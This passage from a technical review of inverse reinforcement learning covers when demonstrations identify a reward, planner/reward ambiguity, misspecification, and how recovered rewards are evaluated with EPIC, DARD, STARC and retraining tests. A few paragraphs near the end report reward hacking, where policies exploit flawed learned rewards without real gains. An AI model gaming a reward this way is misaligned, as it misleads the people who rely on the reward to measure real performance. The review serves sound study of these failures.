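| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ for all starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments | Impossible transitions only |

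An optimal expert's actions reveal the least about the reward. We can choose any value for each state, give the expert's actions the rewards that produce those values, and give the other actions any rewards that make them worse. If both states have a value of 0, the expert's two actions have a reward of 0, and the others could have a reward of −0.01 or −100. A Boltzmann-rational expert makes more mistakes when they lose less value, so the frequency of its mistakes reveals how much worse the other actions are.

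Comparisons of short fragments can detect shaping. Suppose someone compares one step of staying in A with one step of switching to B. The true reward is 0 for both, so the person would choose each half the time. Under the shaped reward, the person would choose the switch 88.1% of the time at β = 2. But this test works only if people judge a fragment solely by the rewards within it. A person who also considers where the fragment ends would prefer to arrive in B, even under the true reward.

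The noise in the comparisons shows how much better one option is than another, so comparisons without noise determine less about the reward. For example, doubling all the rewards would not change any noiseless comparison. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each is affected by changes to the reward that don't affect the other. But in a single environment, most sources are unaffected by similar changes, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

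### Experts in two environments

Cao and colleagues prove that data from two experts can determine a reward that data from one can't, provided the experts have the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. For each expert, the formula above gives the reward in terms of that expert's unknown values. Setting the two expressions equal produces a system of linear equations for the values. If the two environments differ enough, the solution is unique up to a constant. If no solution exists, no single reward explains both experts' behavior, so at least one assumption is wrong.

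*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuitive version of "enough". The reward remains ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change it in exactly the same way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, place these two matrices side by side, then stack the results for all the actions:

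```
[ I − γ_1 P1_a     I − γ_2 P2_a ]

reward identifiable up to a constant   ⇔   rank = 2 × (number of states) − 1
```

P1_a and P2_a are the transition matrices for action a in the two environments. The rank is one less than its maximum because a constant potential always changes the rewards in the same way in both.

If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. One takes the differences between the transition matrices of the first action and each of the others, and the stacked differences must have a rank of one less than the number of states. In the two-state example, there is only one difference:

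```
P_stay − P_switch =  |  1  −1 |        rank 1 = 2 − 1
                     | −1   1 |
```

Two experts with different discount factors are therefore enough. Suppose both have β = 2. The expert with γ = 0.5 switches out of A 73.1% of the time under both the true and the shaped reward. The expert with γ = 0.9 switches 85.8% of the time under the true reward but only 55.0% under the shaped one, because this expert gives more weight to the deduction after entering B.

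A change in dynamics can also distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. In the rewired version of the example, where "stay" moves the agent, an expert in A with the true reward would choose "stay" 73.1% of the time to get to B. Under the shaped reward, it would choose "stay" only 4.7% of the time, because "switch" would give a reward of 1 for remaining in A.

With limited data, passing the rank test may not be enough to determine the reward. If the discount factors were 0.5 and 0.55, the second expert would switch 75.0% of the time under the true reward and 71.1% under the shaped one. We would need about 500 recorded choices in A for this difference to be twice the standard error. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the solution of the linear system is to small errors. Rolland and colleagues give a version of their test for transition probabilities estimated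 from data, which requires the matrix to pass by a margin that depends on the estimation error.

Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed. A 100-cell grid also passed, with random moves occurring 40% of the time for one expert and 20% for the other. Such pairs of experts may be hard to find outside simulations, because they must share exactly the same reward and the researcher must know each expert's discount factor and dynamics. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert who adapts as the environment changes could replace the pair, which they think would suit economic data.

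Some rewards remain ambiguous however many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose future depends only on its own past. An expert may enjoy sunny days, but if no action affects the weather, the expert's choices can't reveal that preference. In one of their tests, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. Identifying the reward required the matrix to have rank 799, but its rank was only 552.

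Rolland and colleagues solved this problem with a stronger assumption, that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and investment). The data then determined all three weights exactly. No unknown constant remained in the reward, because no combination of the three quantities is constant.

### Episodes with a known end

A single expert can be enough if the episodes have a fixed length that both the expert and the observer know. On the last step, there is no future reward to consider, so the expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward. In state A of the two-state example, the true reward is 0 for both actions, so the expert chooses each half the time on that step. Under the shaped reward, it would switch 88.1% of the time.

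The last step therefore shows that the true rewards for staying and switching are equal within each state. One step earlier, the expert switches out of A 73.1% of the time, which shows that B is worth 1 more than A. Two-step episodes that start in A are enough to find all four rewards up to a constant.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version for maximum entropy experts in deterministic environments. They draw a graph in which each state-action pair is a point and arrows show which pairs can follow it. If every point can be reached from every other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant for sufficiently long episodes if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. An action that leaves the agent where it is, such as "stay", guarantees aperiodicity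 because it creates a loop of length 1.

To see why periodicity is a problem, suppose both actions always move the agent to the other state. Its starting state then determines when it is in A and when it is in B, so its actions can't reveal which it prefers. Kim and colleagues advise researchers who study mice in a maze to let the mice stay still if they choose.

Random transitions can also keep the data from determining the reward. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a completely random state, so an expert acts at random whichever state it prefers. Cao and colleagues extended the earlier result to some environments with random transitions. They require that the actions vary enough in their consequences and that any separate reward for the last state is known.

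These results apply only to experts who plan for the end of the episode. An expert who ignores the end, or doesn't know when it will come, may behave the same way on the last step as on any other.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

In adversarial IRL, Fu and colleagues made the reward identifiable by allowing it to depend only on the current state. Cao and colleagues found the condition for this to work. Their proof starts from the fact that a state-only reward is the same for every action, so differences between actions must come entirely from the values of the next states:

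```
(1/β) log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = γ Σ_s' ( P(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, b) ) v(s')
```

In the two-state example, this gives 0.5 = 0.5 × (v(B) − v(A)), so v(B) exceeds v(A) by 1. This difference determines the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues show that Fu and colleagues' condition, that the environment link all its states, isn't enough by itself for the data to determine the reward. In an environment with only one action, all the states may be linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behavior gives no information about the reward. The condition is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if the number of independent actions in each state equals the number of possible next states.

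The equation also tests the state-only assumption, because there are usually more action probabilities than unknown values. If the assumption holds, the two-state expert must be equally likely to end up in B from either state. The mixed group of experts in an earlier section, who stayed put 60.7% of the time in both states, fails this test, so no state-only reward fits their records. But passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because the expert in the example could have the shaped reward, which depends on the action and produces the same choices.

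To infer the right reward, we need something other than the demonstrations to justify assuming that it depends only on the state. If a driver wants to arrive on time and also dislikes braking, a state-only reward may penalize the places where the driver brakes rather than braking itself.

### Will the reward work in a new environment?

When only the dynamics change, potential shaping is harmless if the reward remains a function of the next state. If a failed switch leaves the agent in A, the shaping term becomes 0.5 × Φ(A) − Φ(A), which is 0 in the example, so the agent no longer gains from futile attempts. Recording the reward by state and action alone causes the problem, because it fixes the shaping term at its value under the old dynamics.

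The problem remains even if the learned reward can depend on the next state. In the original environment, "switch" always leads from A to B, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the reward for taking "switch" and staying in A. A learner could assign that reward any value, including 100.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. For any true reward and any table of numbers, one for each state and action, some other reward fits the original Q-values perfectly but has those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment, wherever the transition probabilities have changed. For example, if "switch" used to succeed 80% of the time and now succeeds 50% of the time, a reward of −2 for success and 8 for failure used to average 0, which is the true reward in A, but now averages 3. Other values for the two rewards could keep the old average at 0 and give any new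 average.

Transfer doesn't always require a fully identified reward. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward that fits two experts will produce the right policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with wind, the reward remained ambiguous because no action affects the wind, but after observing four experts under different wind patterns, they could train an optimal agent for a new pattern. In the investment example, they observed firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the reward still worked when the standard deviation was 0.6.

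Their theorem concerns the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the observed behaviour. A decision is safe if every reward in this set leads to it. In the two-state example, the set consists of all shaped versions of the true reward. If switching out of A stops working, an agent in B should stay there under rewards where Φ(B) − Φ(A) is below 2 and leave under rewards where it is above 2, so the demonstrations can't determine whether the agent should stay or leave.

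### What a posterior adds

A latent-variable model adds a prior to the feasible set, which turns it into a probability distribution. With a standard normal prior on each of the four rewards and unlimited demonstrations, the posterior is:

| | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior mean | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

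The standard deviations show that the means are unreliable. The demonstrations have removed exactly half of the total variance, and further demonstrations in the same environment would remove no more.

For the broken switch, the posterior probability that an agent should leave B is 9.0%, which a cautious designer could take into account. But this number comes from the prior. If the prior had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the same demonstrations would give 32.7%. A posterior describes the uncertainty that remains given the prior, but it can't replace the missing evidence. VAE codes have the same limitation when different codes explain the data equally well.

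An approximate posterior may look certain even when the data don't determine the reward. The four rewards are strongly correlated in the exact posterior, because only certain combinations of them fit the behaviour. Suppose an encoder outputs an independent Gaussian for each reward and is trained on the exact ELBO. If the Gaussians were wide, most samples would be combinations of rewards that explain the expert's actions badly. The standard deviations that maximise the ELBO therefore shrink towards zero as the number of demonstrations grows, even though those of the exact posterior never fall below 0.55. The encoders of AVRIL and MAVRL output independent Gaussians, whereas QVIRL, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, represents the correlations.

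### If we don't know how rational the expert is

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, but nobody knows how people do this. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for the rule that maps a reward to a policy, and ask whether an observer can infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour.

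Without further assumptions, it can't. For any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward, if only by ignoring the reward altogether. All of the following explain an expert who always switches in A and stays in B:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | Being in B pays 1 |
| Minimises total reward | Being in A pays 1 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Switching in A and staying in B each pay 1 |
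| Always switches in A and stays in B | Zero everywhere |

Observing the expert in more environments doesn't help, because a planner that minimises a reward behaves like one that maximises its negative in all of them. This makes the problem more serious than potential shaping. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that an agent can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Whatever policy it chooses, some compatible reward makes its shortfall from the best policy at least half the worst possible shortfall.

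Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate the policy with a few extra instructions, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The explanations in the last two rows of the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity. A realistic account of a person has to separate what the person wants from dozens of biases, which takes more information. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't even use simplicity to determine whether the person likes or dislikes something.

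Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

The same problem arises in a latent-variable model that infers β along with the reward. Suppose that β is either 2 or −2, where the negative value describes an expert who prefers worse actions, and that the reward is in either A or B. If all four combinations have equal prior probability, the probability that the reward is in B remains 0.5 however often the expert switches out of A. If the prior probability of β = 2 is instead 95%, the probability that the reward is in B can rise to at most 95%.

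Researchers have responded by adding assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. This works only if the model includes the right biases. Another approach learns the planner from data, either by assuming that people are close to noisily rational or by using tasks where their reward is already known. If we know that an expert wants to be in B and see it go there, we can rule out β = −2, and then infer its reward elsewhere if its planner stays the same. In an empirical study, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in two separate steps and found significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

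One could also treat apparent mistakes as the result of making the best use of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

These responses are all consistent with the theorem, because each relies on information that the observed behaviour doesn't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that simple "normative assumptions" could be enough, and point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The theorem is therefore mainly an argument against the hope that a sufficiently powerful learner could do without such assumptions, rather than against IRL itself.

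### If the assumed behaviour model is wrong

Any assumption about a person's planner will be at least slightly wrong. The question is then whether a small error in the behaviour model leads to a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, compare the model f that the learner assumes with the process g that produces the behaviour. Their main condition for f to be robust is

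```
if  f(inferred reward) = g(true reward)   then   distance(inferred, true) ≤ ε
```

This must hold for every pair of rewards, under a distance that ignores shaping and scale. The assumed model must also be able to produce any policy the expert might follow. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for robustness and conclude that, in IRL, a very small error in the behaviour model can cause a very large error in the reward.

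A wrong discount factor shows how this can happen. Suppose the two-state expert has the true reward and γ = 0.9, so it switches out of A 85.8% of the time, but the learner assumes γ = 0.5. The following reward then fits the expert's behaviour perfectly:

```
A, stay: 0      A, switch: 2.5      B, stay: −0.7      B, switch: −3.2
```

Under this reward, the best policy is to move to B when γ = 0.5 but to stay in A for ever when γ = 0.9. Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only for the discount factor in its formula, so a learner that uses the wrong discount factor can't tell which changes to the reward are harmless. A prior that favours small rewards would make this particular reward unlikely, but it can't guarantee that the learner finds the right one.

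People may not have a fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, meaning they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. People are also often sensitive to risk, while the standard models assume they care only about the average return.

The learner may also be wrong about what the expert could have done. Suppose a locked door keeps the expert in A, but the learner believes the expert can leave at any time. With β = 2, each step spent in A then raises the learner's odds that A gives the reward by a factor of 2.72. After five steps, the learner is 99.3% sure that it does, although the expert had no choice. Freedman and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate discuss, found that errors about the available options are catastrophic in some cases.

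Skalse and Abate report more encouraging results from Chan and colleagues (2021), who tested IRL with many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models could cause large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The theory requires a guarantee for every possible reward, whereas an experiment measures the error for the rewards the researchers chose, so these results don't contradict the theory.

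Hong and colleagues (2022) also studied how errors in the behaviour model affect the reward, but assumed that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. They also criticise the assumption of strong log-concavity, a condition on the shape of the likelihood, because Hong and colleagues leave open whether it normally holds.

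## How should a recovered reward be tested?

A recovered reward can pass a test without being what the expert wants, so it helps to run the same test on a control, a reward that we know is only a copy of the expert's behaviour. One such control is the logarithm of the expert's policy, divided by β. For the two-state expert with β = 2, it gives −0.157 for each action that leads to B and −0.657 for each action that leads to A, and it assigns these values to the actions rather than to the states they lead to. If the control passes a test, then passing that test doesn't confirm that a reward is what the expert wants, though failing it can still show that a reward is bad.

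### Predicting held-out actions

The easiest test doesn't require knowing the true reward. One infers a reward from some of the demonstrations, computes the policy it implies, and measures the probability that policy gives to the expert's actions in the remaining demonstrations. If the probability is low, the reward, the assumed β or the model of the expert is wrong, but a high probability is only weak evidence that the reward is right, because the control predicts the expert's actions perfectly.

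The test may also fail to separate good rewards from bad ones. Bajgar and colleagues measured how far each method's predicted action probabilities were from ValueWalk's on their 100 gridworlds, using a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). QVIRL's distance was 0.207 and AVRIL's was 0.250. These distances are similar, but policies planned on QVIRL's rewards earned most of the possible return, while those planned on AVRIL's did worse than random policies.

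### Measuring the return of a policy

In simulations, where the researchers know the true reward, they can calculate the expected value difference:

```
EVD = V(optimal policy) − V(policy that is optimal for the recovered reward)
```

Both values use the true reward. Starting from A in the two-state example, the optimal policy earns 1 and a coin-flipping policy earns 0.5, so its EVD is 0.5. The control has an EVD of 0, as does every reward that makes an agent switch in A and stay in B.

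Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it can mislead. The policy may do badly because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed, even if the reward is right, and it may do well even if the reward is wrong. For example, suppose a user ranks three places, and the learned reward swaps the second and third. The agent goes to the user's first choice, but if that place becomes unreachable, it goes to the third choice instead of the second.

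A high game score is even weaker evidence. It measures only the return of one policy, and agents can collect points for reasons unrelated to the expert, such as curiosity or staying alive. This may explain part of GIRIL's success. On Space Invaders, AVRIL scored almost as high as QVIRL but predicted the expert's actions far less accurately.

### Training a new policy from scratch

Many methods train a policy and a reward together, and their published scores often measure that policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that such scores don't show that a method has learned a reward. They propose freezing the reward, training a new policy on it from random initial weights, and measuring the new policy's return under the true reward.

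Gleave and colleagues found a failure of this kind when they applied adversarial IRL to the maze that Fu and colleagues had used. The table shows average true returns, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Reward used for training | Policy trained with the reward | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
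| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The original policies performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, but the rewards could not be used to train a new policy. Fu and colleagues had reported that the state-only version worked even after the opening moved, so its success seems to depend on details of the training.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only for the transitions that the original policy made. A new policy starts by acting almost at random, so it makes many other transitions. McKinney and colleagues found the same problem in rewards learned from simulated comparisons on HalfCheetah. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons raised its return but lowered the returns of new policies. They learned ten rewards for each amount of training and trained five new policies on each reward. With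 the most training, nearly all the compared fragments came from good behaviour. They suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about how to get from bad behaviour to good.

The mechanism was visible in a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the data contained little information about the outer one, and a single reward network sometimes assigned very high rewards there. Some of the new policies pursued these rewards and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced the false high rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. Averaging had little effect on the original policies' scores, so those scores would not have revealed the improvement.

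The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a flawed reward using human feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose task fell when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair, but a reward that needs this precaution probably still contains errors that longer training can exploit.

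The control passes this test as well, because the dynamics haven't changed.

### Changing the dynamics

The control finally fails in the rewired environment, where "stay" moves the agent, because it leaves an agent that starts in A stuck there.

The test environment has to differ from the training environment in a way that can expose errors in the recovered reward. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards that have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of the rewards makes a longer route away from a cliff worth taking. A test that moved the goal but still let every move succeed might miss this difference.

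Villin and colleagues tested rewards on 1,000 new sets of dynamics and recorded the largest loss, a stricter test than the average. Their random environments had 20 states and five actions, and each method learned from 100 demonstrations, in either one environment or ten. In the "evenly varied" sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two of the ten environments. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some environments were much more alike than others. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

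| Method and source of demonstrations | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| IRL, ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, ten environments, chosen by expected information | 2.9 | 12.6 |

IRL did slightly worse than cloning when the demonstrations came from one environment, although transfer is the main reason to infer a reward. It did better when they came from several environments. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, so more demonstrations from those environments can't reduce it. Testing only in the training environments would miss the second part.

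### Comparing the numbers with the true reward

When the true reward is known, comparing its values directly with those of the recovered reward can make equivalent rewards look different. For example, the true and shaped two-state rewards from the previous section have a correlation of −0.71, even though they imply the same policy.

It can also make very different rewards look the same. Suppose a nearly perfect expert, with β = 10, provides a very long record. Only about one transition in 22,000 is "stay" in A. A recovered reward is exactly right except that it gives 1.1 for this transition instead of 0. Its average absolute error over the record is 0.00005. But staying in A for ever now seems to be worth 2.2, so for an agent in B:

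```
stay in B for ever             2
move to A and stay there       1 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 2.1
```

The agent therefore leaves B and stays in A, which gives it the lowest true return any policy could earn. Average error weights each transition by how often the expert makes it, so it gives little weight to the rare transition that the new agent makes at every step. When the data cover every transition, a small enough average error rules out this outcome, but here the error would have to be below about 0.00002. The rarer a transition is in the data, the lower this limit becomes.

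Reward models for language models have the same problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that accuracy on test comparisons is related to the regret of the resulting policy, the return it loses by maximising the learned reward, but that this relationship weakens when the test prompts differ from those the policy will face. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models accurate on other systems' responses but not on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking, where the learned reward rises without a matching gain in the true one. Accuracy alone did not reliably predict how much a policy would improve. The spread of the rewards also mattered, because a policy learns slowly if all its responses score about the same.

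For two of its harder robot tasks, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* checks whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. This takes less compute than training a policy, but it can't show whether some other, worse trajectory would score higher than both.

### EPIC: removing potential shaping

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to recognise equivalent rewards without training a policy. It first converts each reward into a standard form:

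```
C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γ R(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γ R(S, A, S') ]
```

The capital letters inside the expectation are random states and actions, drawn independently. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers the average R(s, A, S') by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. The term for s' works in the same way, and the last term removes what is left, which is a constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

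```
EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )
```

With γ = 0.5 and uniform distributions, the two-state rewards become:

| | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Standard form of both | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The standard forms are identical, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. For the opposite reward, which is 1 in A, all the signs in the last row change, and the distance is 1. EPIC ignores scale as well as shaping, so a low distance does not guarantee that the reward predicts how often an imperfect expert makes mistakes.

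The distance depends on which transitions are included. Over the four transitions that can occur in the original environment, the control's distance from the true reward is 0. If we also include the four that cannot occur there, such as taking "switch" in A and staying in A, the distance is 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards. These four are the transitions that become possible in the rewired environment.

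In the maze, EPIC distances agreed with the retraining results. When computed on transitions from a random policy, the distance was 0.036 for a reward fitted to the true reward values and 0.069 for one learned from comparisons, and both rewards trained good policies. The two adversarial IRL rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78.

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near a distant "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that state, and an expert has no reason to go there. The measured distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on random transitions and 0.00005 on the expert's, but policies trained on the mirage reward failed completely, with an average return of −30.4. Only a mixture of random and expert behaviour reached the mirage often enough to raise the measured distance to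 0.40.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. If R_A is the true reward, the return lost by following the optimal policy for R_B is at most

```
16 K ‖R_A‖ / (1 − γ)  ×  EPIC distance
```

Here ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the rewards. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its probability in the test set is at least its probability under either optimal policy at any step. If the test set omits a transition that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't hold. Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. In the two-state example, K is 4 when the test set is an even mix of the four possible transitions. If ‖R_A‖ is the root mean square of the rewards, 0.71, the bound is about 90 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.011.

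### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

EPIC's averages combine states at random, so they include transitions that can't happen. A learned reward has no data on a robot that teleports across a room, and its output there may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of the environment. Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses the standard form

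```
C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γ R(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γ R(S', A, S'') ]
```

where S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' one that can follow s'. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC.

In a comparison of the measures on a simulated robot arm, a reward fitted to labelled transitions trained policies with an average return of 82.3, while one learned from comparisons trained policies with an average return of 32.8. On random transitions, the worse reward was closer to the true reward by EPIC distance (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one). DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one, but the small gap did not show how much worse the policies trained on the worse reward were.

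DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay the same, so it loses EPIC's main advantage for testing transfer. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward depends on its distance to the goal. Small errors in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences in reward between transitions.

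### STARC: bounding the loss from both sides

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise both measures in *STARC*. Neither is designed to remove S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual outcomes but not their average. EPIC's guarantee also depends on the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same total reward. DARD has no proven guarantee, and impossible transitions can still affect one of its terms.

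STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. One version uses the value V of a fixed policy, such as acting at random:

```
c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ] − V(s)

distance   = ½ ‖ c(R_1) / ‖c(R_1)‖  −  c(R_2) / ‖c(R_2)‖ ‖
```

The expectation over s' removes S'-redistribution, the values remove shaping, and the division removes scale. For both the true and the shaped two-state rewards, c is again −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, so their distance is 0. Skalse and Abate explain that two rewards rank policies in almost the same order when their distance is near 0 and in almost the opposite order when it is near 1, and that nearly all pairs are about 0.5 apart.

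Suppose someone uses a recovered reward R_2 to replace one policy with another that scores at least as high under R_2. The loss under the true reward R_1, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between R_1 and R_2. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times that distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The constants depend on the environment, and the proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions.

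The guarantee holds for the dynamics used to calculate the distance. In the original two-state environment, the control has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, because both rank all policies in the same order. In the rewired environment, its c and the true reward's c have opposite signs for every action, and the distance is 1. A STARC distance can therefore be a strict test of transfer, but only if the researcher calculates it for the new environment.

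Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. In a continuous robot task, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the results were much less accurate. The estimated distance, without the factor of ½, was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, which should have been 0 apart, and 1.71 between a reward and its negative. The estimates still put the four rewards they tested in the right order, so they may be useful for choosing between rewards but not for certifying one.

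Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC's values can take almost as much computation as training a policy. They also show that EPIC performs poorly on sparse data. A 10 by 10 grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of these transitions. On a larger grid with the same restriction, EPIC was hardly better at recognising equivalent rewards than a plain correlation. Their own distance, SRRD, adds averages over the transitions in the data, and it gave equivalent rewards distances much closer to zero.

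### Checking the uncertainty and the inner workings

Calibration on simulated experts shows whether a method's uncertainty is sound when its assumptions hold, but not whether a real expert satisfies them.

Interpretability methods examine what a reward network responds to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. In one gridworld, the learned reward closely matched the true one on the training transitions, but the maps suggested that it followed a different rule. In a new environment, a second goal block distorted the learned reward. A policy trained on this distorted reward still did well by luck, but a different object that destroys the goal would have attracted the agent.

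Saliency maps therefore help to find cases worth testing, but those cases still have to be tested. Potential shaping can also mislead someone inspecting a reward. Gleave and colleagues show two gridworld rewards that look different as coloured maps but have an EPIC distance of 0. It therefore makes sense to convert rewards to a standard form before plotting them.

### When nobody knows the true reward

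For doctors, drivers and mice, no true reward is available for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and giving more credence to a result that several of them share. This works only if the methods don't share a mistake, such as a wrong discount factor. They also suggest learning a stand-in for the true reward from a much larger set of human data. If the stand-in is within an EPIC distance ε of the true reward, any other reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in. But ε is unknown unless one can query the true reward.

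Nyanhongo and colleagues use rewards to identify agents. They infer a reward from each trajectory and check whether the most similar rewards come from the same agent, in settings that include StarCraft II and intensive-care records. SRRD was better at this than EPIC or DARD. Success shows that the rewards contain information about the agents, but a clone of each agent's policy would also contain such information.

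New demonstrations under changed conditions are a more convincing test. Villin and colleagues note that a robotics lab can easily alter the position, mass or friction of objects. The lab could infer a reward from demonstrations in some of these conditions and use it to predict the expert's actions in another. In state A of the rewired environment, the expert would choose "stay" with probability 73.1% under the true reward and 26.9% under the control. Ten observed choices there would typically favour the true reward by about 100 to 1.

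Few methods have been tested this rigorously. In the table, "new policy" means a policy trained or planned from scratch on the recovered reward, and a dash means no result is known.

| Method | Comparison with true reward | New policy, same dynamics | New policy, changed dynamics | Held-out choices | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | Failed on objectworld | Passed (helicopter) | – | Passed (taxi routes) | Not applicable |
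| Adversarial IRL | Failed in a maze | Failed in a maze | Passed in one study, failed in another | – | Not applicable |
| VLB-IRL | – | – | – | – | – |
| CWAE-IRL | Unclear; a constant might do as well | – | – | – | – |
| GIRIL | – | High scores, perhaps from curiosity | – | – | Not applicable |
| V-MAIL and MPAIL2 | – | – | – | – | Not applicable |
| AVRIL | Failed on gridworlds | Matched doctors; failed on gridworlds | – | Good in intensive care, poor on Atari | Failed |
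| IQ-Learn | Correlation of 0.99 on Hopper | – | – | Worse than QVIRL on Atari | Not applicable |
| ValueWalk | Slightly better than the prior | Passed on gridworlds | – | – | Passed on gridworlds |
| QVIRL | Slightly better than the prior | Passed on gridworlds | – | Best of four on Atari | Passed on gridworlds |
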